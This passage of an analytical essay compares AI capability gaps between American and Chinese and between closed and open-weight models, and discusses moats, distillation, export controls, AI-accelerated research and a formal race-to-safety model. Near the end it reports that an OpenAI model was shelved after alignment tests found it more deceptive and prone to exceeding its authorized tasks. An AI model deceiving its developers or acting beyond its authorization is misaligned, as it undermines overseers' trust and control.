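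The best American model led the best Chinese one by 39 Arena points (2.7%), up from 5 points in February 2025. A 39-point lead corresponds to an expected win rate of 56%. Stanford HAI nevertheless wrote in its chapter highlights that the gap between the two countries had "effectively closed". That is a reasonable description of voters' preferences, but the gap had grown since the previous year, and the American lead on the ECI in the same month was about 10 points.

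The best closed model led the best open-weight model by 49 points (3.4%), up from 7 points in August 2024. A 49-point lead corresponds to an expected win rate of 57%. The top Chinese model was no longer the top open-weight model. Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, the top Chinese model, scored 1,464, and GLM-5, the top open-weight model, scored 1,454.

### Kimi K3 and the standings in late 2026

The next large change came on July 16, 2026, when Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters whose weights it planned to release later that month. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had moved into the top tier overnight, after American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. K3 took first place in Arena's ranking for front-end coding, which covers the visible part of websites and apps. It scored 1,679 points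 to Claude Fable 5's 1,631, which means it would be expected to win 57% of comparisons between the two. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued that China had caught up.

K3 was much weaker at difficult mathematics. The Decoder reported that it scored about 39% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level problems, while some models from OpenAI and Anthropic came close to 90%. In preliminary tests, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute found that K3 had stronger cyber capabilities than the earlier Chinese model GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models.

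scaling01 calculated K3's lag on two indexes, using the release dates of the American models just above and just below it. The result was 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis index and 4.4 to 5.3 months on the ECI. The ECI figure used a preliminary score of about 155.5. Epoch AI's score in September was higher, at 157.33, but K3 still fell between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, so the lag was the same. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, put it at no less than four months, with a median guess of six.

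The broader evidence suggests that K3 was several months behind, despite the claim that it had caught up. K3's best results were in coding and agent tasks, while the ECI covers a wider range of abilities. The lag is somewhat uncertain because the ECI error ranges of K3 and Claude Fable 5 just overlap.

scaling01 projected a longer lag for future Chinese models, which would reach the level of Anthropic's Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it. This projection assumes that recent trends continue, and it uses an estimate of Mythos Preview's level because Epoch AI had not scored the model.

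Later reports also differed depending on what they measured. Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap between American and Chinese models at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported that the gap was around 3% by October, the lowest on record.

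A September report from Mozilla put Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach nine months.

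## What a narrow gap means for lead times and competition

Nearly equal test scores among the leading models aren't enough to conclude that AI companies can't protect an advantage, that a leader who slowed down would soon lose first place, or that close rivals have little time for safety work. Each conclusion needs further premises.

### The no-moat argument

In business, a moat is a lasting advantage that rivals can't copy. In May 2023 the research firm SemiAnalysis published a leaked memo by a Google researcher under the title *We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI*. The weights of Meta's LLaMA model had leaked two months earlier, and hobbyists had quickly learned to adapt it on cheap hardware. The researcher argued that free models were improving faster than Google's, and that customers wouldn't pay for a restricted model once a free one was about as good.

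The memo's forecast that free models would catch up was early. In that same month, GPT-4 led the best open-weight model, Vicuna-13B, by 174 Arena points in the series that Stanford HAI published in 2026, which gives GPT-4 an expected win rate of 73%. By August 2024 the lead had fallen to 7 points, so the forecast had come true on this measure, at least for a while. This is the part of the argument that convergence could validate, as the AI Index put it in 2025. Whether customers then stop paying is a separate question that requires market evidence.

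Some of the market evidence favors the memo. xAI, founded in March 2023, had a model that rivaled the leaders by August 2024, according to Stanford HAI. Much smaller models could also reach a given level of performance. In 2022 the smallest model to score above 60% on MMLU had 540 billion parameters, and by 2024 a model with 3.8 billion could do it. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. Falling prices are ambiguous evidence, however, since cheaper computing would lower them even in a market with little competition.

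Revenue is harder to reconcile with the memo. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Customers paid for closed models even though free ones were close behind for much of that time. A lead of a few months is evidently worth money, even if every model soon loses its advantage.

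Market shares did shift. By Todd's figures, OpenAI's revenue grew three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so Anthropic's revenue roughly tripled each year relative to OpenAI's. OpenAI's early fame didn't lock its customers in. But the company gaining on it was another rich developer of closed models, whereas the memo's author expected open models to win.

The memo's author may have missed one moat, the cost of staying at the frontier. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A newcomer can cheaply reproduce what the leaders could do two years ago, but few companies can afford to match their next model. Inflection, an American startup, showed in March 2024 that matching a model isn't enough to keep a company independent. It released a model that roughly matched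 GPT-4 with 40% of the computing resources, and two weeks later Microsoft took over much of the company in a $650 million deal that Stanford HAI describes as an acquisition.

In the 2026 edition, Stanford HAI argued that capability was "no longer a clear differentiator" and that competition was moving toward cost, reliability and usefulness in particular fields. Its tests of professional work partly support this. In tax, mortgage processing, corporate finance and law, the top 15 models were sometimes within three percentage points of one another, yet scores ranged from 60% to 90%, so all of them still made many mistakes. AI agents failed about one in three attempts on structured tests. A customer choosing among such models has good reason to compare prices and failure rates. But a model that fails less often is also more capable, so capability still matters when competition shifts toward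 reliability. Capability also clearly separated models on hard mathematics, where Kimi K3 scored less than half as much as the best American models.

### How followers catch up

People who believe leads are short think followers can catch up easily. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how companies with a tenth of the leaders' computing power, or compute, might keep pace. Many Chinese and open-weight developers are in this position. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as two of them, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai), combined. A shortcut helps followers catch up only if it helps them more than the leaders, because leaders who can also use it still have ten times the compute.

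Followers can reproduce a leader's methods from published papers or from hints in a product announcement. After Google DeepMind revealed AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team built a rival within seven months, knowing only the broad design. It scored 80.3% on a standard accuracy measure, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2. Several companies released reasoning models within months of o1. But even a company that understood a rival's new model on the day it came out might need three months for its own training run, and the leader would be advancing all that time. Epoch AI found that MiniMax and Zhipu spent much more of their compute on experiments than on final training runs, so copying hadn't removed their need for research.

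Hiring also spreads knowledge between companies, though richer companies have an advantage in recruiting. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Researchers move in both directions between leading companies and smaller ones.

A follower can also make training cheaper with its own inventions. A shortage of chips gives developers a reason to use them efficiently, and DeepSeek produced several important methods, including GRPO, which trains a model to reason by comparing groups of its answers, without a separate model to judge them. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train and, much more speculatively, that o1 took ten times as many. But DeepSeek published its methods, so richer rivals could use them too, and some inventions save more in larger training runs.

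The route that most favors followers is training on a leader's outputs, often loosely called distillation. The follower sends many prompts to the stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. This doesn't take much data. DeepSeek used 800,000 examples, about 4 billion tokens, to transfer much of R1's ability to smaller models. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, and Epoch AI calculates that MiniMax's alleged 10 million exchanges could have yielded 100 billion tokens. Epoch AI guesses that distillation makes a follower's compute go several times further, which would narrow a tenfold compute disadvantage but not remove it.

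Distillation also affects how to interpret the convergence finding, because it closes some score gaps much more than others. R1 scored 97.3% on MATH, one of the four fixed tests in the Index's comparison, and a distilled model with 7 billion parameters scored 92.8%. On AIME, a harder mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8% and the distilled model 55.5%. Human votes can also understate how much ability a smaller model loses. OpenAI's small models do much worse on tests that require a lot of knowledge, yet voters preferred GPT-5 to its smaller version, GPT-5 mini, only about 56% of the time. That corresponds to about 42 Arena points, more than the 23 that separated Google from DeepSeek in February 2025.

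### From a short lag to a short lead

A company that stays close behind the leader may still be unable to overtake it. Copying methods and training on a leading model's outputs bring a company closer to what the leader has already done. To go further, it needs better ideas of its own or more compute. Epoch AI doubts that poorer companies will innovate faster, since OpenAI and Google developed most of the major advances, including reasoning models. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI have repeatedly overtaken one another, but all four have large computing budgets.

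This is why a time lag can't simply be used as a lead time. In September 2026 the best American model was 5.2 points ahead of the best Chinese one on the ECI. If the American companies had stopped and Chinese progress had continued at 14 points a year, the recent pace of the frontier, Chinese developers would have caught up in about four and a half months. If half of their progress depended on copying new American models, they would have needed about nine months. An American company that stopped alone would have had much less time, because its nearest rivals were other American companies.

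A leading developer can also make it harder for rivals to catch up by keeping its best model private. Rivals then can't train on the model's answers, though they may still learn about the method behind it from former employees.

### Did DeepSeek show that export controls fail?

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, many people took it as proof that the policy had failed. DeepSeek had reported training the underlying model, V3, on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, in a final run costing about $5.6 million. Investors worried that the leaders' expensive hardware was no longer an advantage, and American technology stocks temporarily lost more than a trillion dollars. Some people also argued that the controls had backfired, because scarcity had forced Chinese engineers to become more efficient.

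Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that month in an essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. By his estimate, the cost of reaching a given level of performance was already falling about fourfold a year. V3 came close to American models that were seven to ten months older, so its lower cost was roughly in line with that trend. He also noted that DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 advanced chips. Some were types the United States hadn't yet banned, others had arrived before a ban, and he thought smugglers had very likely brought in the rest. He argued that cheaper training didn't make chips less important, because companies would spend the savings on training still better models. In his view, the controls were meant to keep China from acquiring the millions of chips he expected the best models of 2026 and 2027 to need.

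Amodei had a commercial interest in restraining a competitor, but his point about timing is sound. Nvidia had designed the H800 to comply with the first rules, and the United States didn't ban its export to China until October 2023. R1 was therefore a weak test of the stricter controls, which would take effect gradually as Chinese companies' existing chips became outdated. But it showed that the early rules hadn't stopped a Chinese company from getting close to the frontier with the chips it could get.

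Later evidence is mixed as well. In April 2026 Epoch AI thought the gap was unlikely to narrow much for two or three years, because of the controls and China's difficulties in making its own chips. It quoted Zhipu's chief executive, Tang Jie, as saying that the gap might be widening. Kimi K3 came out three months later, and by September the American lead on the ECI was half what it had been in March. Chinese companies can still smuggle chips or rent them through foreign cloud services, and chip controls don't stop anyone from training on a rival model's answers. Nobody can observe how good Chinese models would have been without the controls, so a narrow gap doesn't show whether the controls were useless or kept China from catching up.

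### AI help with research

Leads could lengthen if the best models speed up work on their successors. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks in 2026 to study this, where they interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true multiple could plausibly be as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

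The estimate relies heavily on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, on which progress was 1.9 times as fast as before. Other ways of analyzing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could accelerate other developers, which suggests that the company takes copying seriously.

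The effect on leads depends on who gets the help. Suppose a leader is 5 points ahead of a follower and both gain 14 points a year, so the follower is about four months behind. The table shows where they stand a year later if one or both double their pace.

| Who speeds up | Score gap after a year | Time lag | Time for the follower to draw level if the leader stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader only | 19 points | 8 months | 16 months |
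| Both | 5 points | 2 months | 2 months |

If only the leader speeds up, to twice the follower's pace, the lead time becomes twice as long as the lag, because the lag depends on the leader's pace and the lead time depends on the follower's. If both speed up equally, the lead time shrinks even though the score gap stays the same.

METR measured Anthropic against its own past, so its finding doesn't show which case is closer to reality. OpenAI is getting help from AI too. Its researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, was doubling about every month in the fall of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Chinese developers can also use AI for research, but they have less compute to run it on, and they can't use the leaders' unreleased models. The blogger Zvi discusses one such model in *Anthropic Risk Report*. It scored 62.8% on a test of substituting for Anthropic's researchers,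 compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. One of his guesses about why Anthropic hadn't released it was that it might accelerate others. AI help seems more likely to lengthen the richest companies' leads over poorer ones than their leads over each other.

### Safety in a close race

The fear that close competition crowds out safety work is older than the current companies. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models it mathematically as a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of c − s wins, so precautions always slow a team down. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity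 between teams. When e equals 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ, which makes its expected payoff about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is s(1 − e). Cutting safety is worthwhile for the second team whenever se is greater than Δ, so the highest level of safety at which the leader is secure is:

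s = Δ/e

With an enmity of 1, a leader ahead by 0.6 can maintain a safety level of 0.6, which leaves a 40% chance of disaster. If the lead shrinks to 0.2, the chance of disaster rises to 80%. Halving the enmity would then lower it to 60%.

Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know only their own capability, and teams that don't know even that. In a state of complete ignorance, a team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε improves its chance of winning by ε/µ, and each extra win is worth se to it. The cost is an extra risk of disaster of ε/n, because it would have won one race in n anyway. These balance when s = µ/(en), so every additional team makes the race more dangerous. The formulas give these chances of disaster when e is 1 and µ is 2, meaning that capability can vary by up to twice as much as a team could gain by giving up all its precautions:

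| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

In this example, more knowledge never makes the race safer. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to take risks, while an uninformed team has to plan for the average case. But public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and capability matters little. Adding teams also reduces the danger when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win in a large field.

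Convergence looks like bad news in this model, since it means a smaller Δ, and every company can see from public leaderboards roughly how close its rivals are. But nobody knows how to convert Arena or ECI points into units of Δ. The model also assumes a race that ends once, with one winner, whereas AI companies release new models every few months and several of them make money at once. And it treats safety only as a disadvantage, leaving out customers, courts and regulators who may punish a company for an unsafe product.

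In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause development if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that such commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic still promised to delay development if it judged both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. This is close to the logic of s = Δ/e, in which a company can be more cautious when its lead is larger. Because the company itself gave competition as the reason, the decision is better evidence of a link between competition and caution than its timing alone would be.

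OpenAI, which faced the same rivals, delayed a release even though the model counts delay as a loss. In September Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The *Journal* reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorized to do. Customers would also have disliked these faults, so in this case caution and commercial interest overlapped more than the formula c − s allows. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the delay lasted only about a month, which is weak evidence of whether a company with close rivals would accept a pause of six months or a year.
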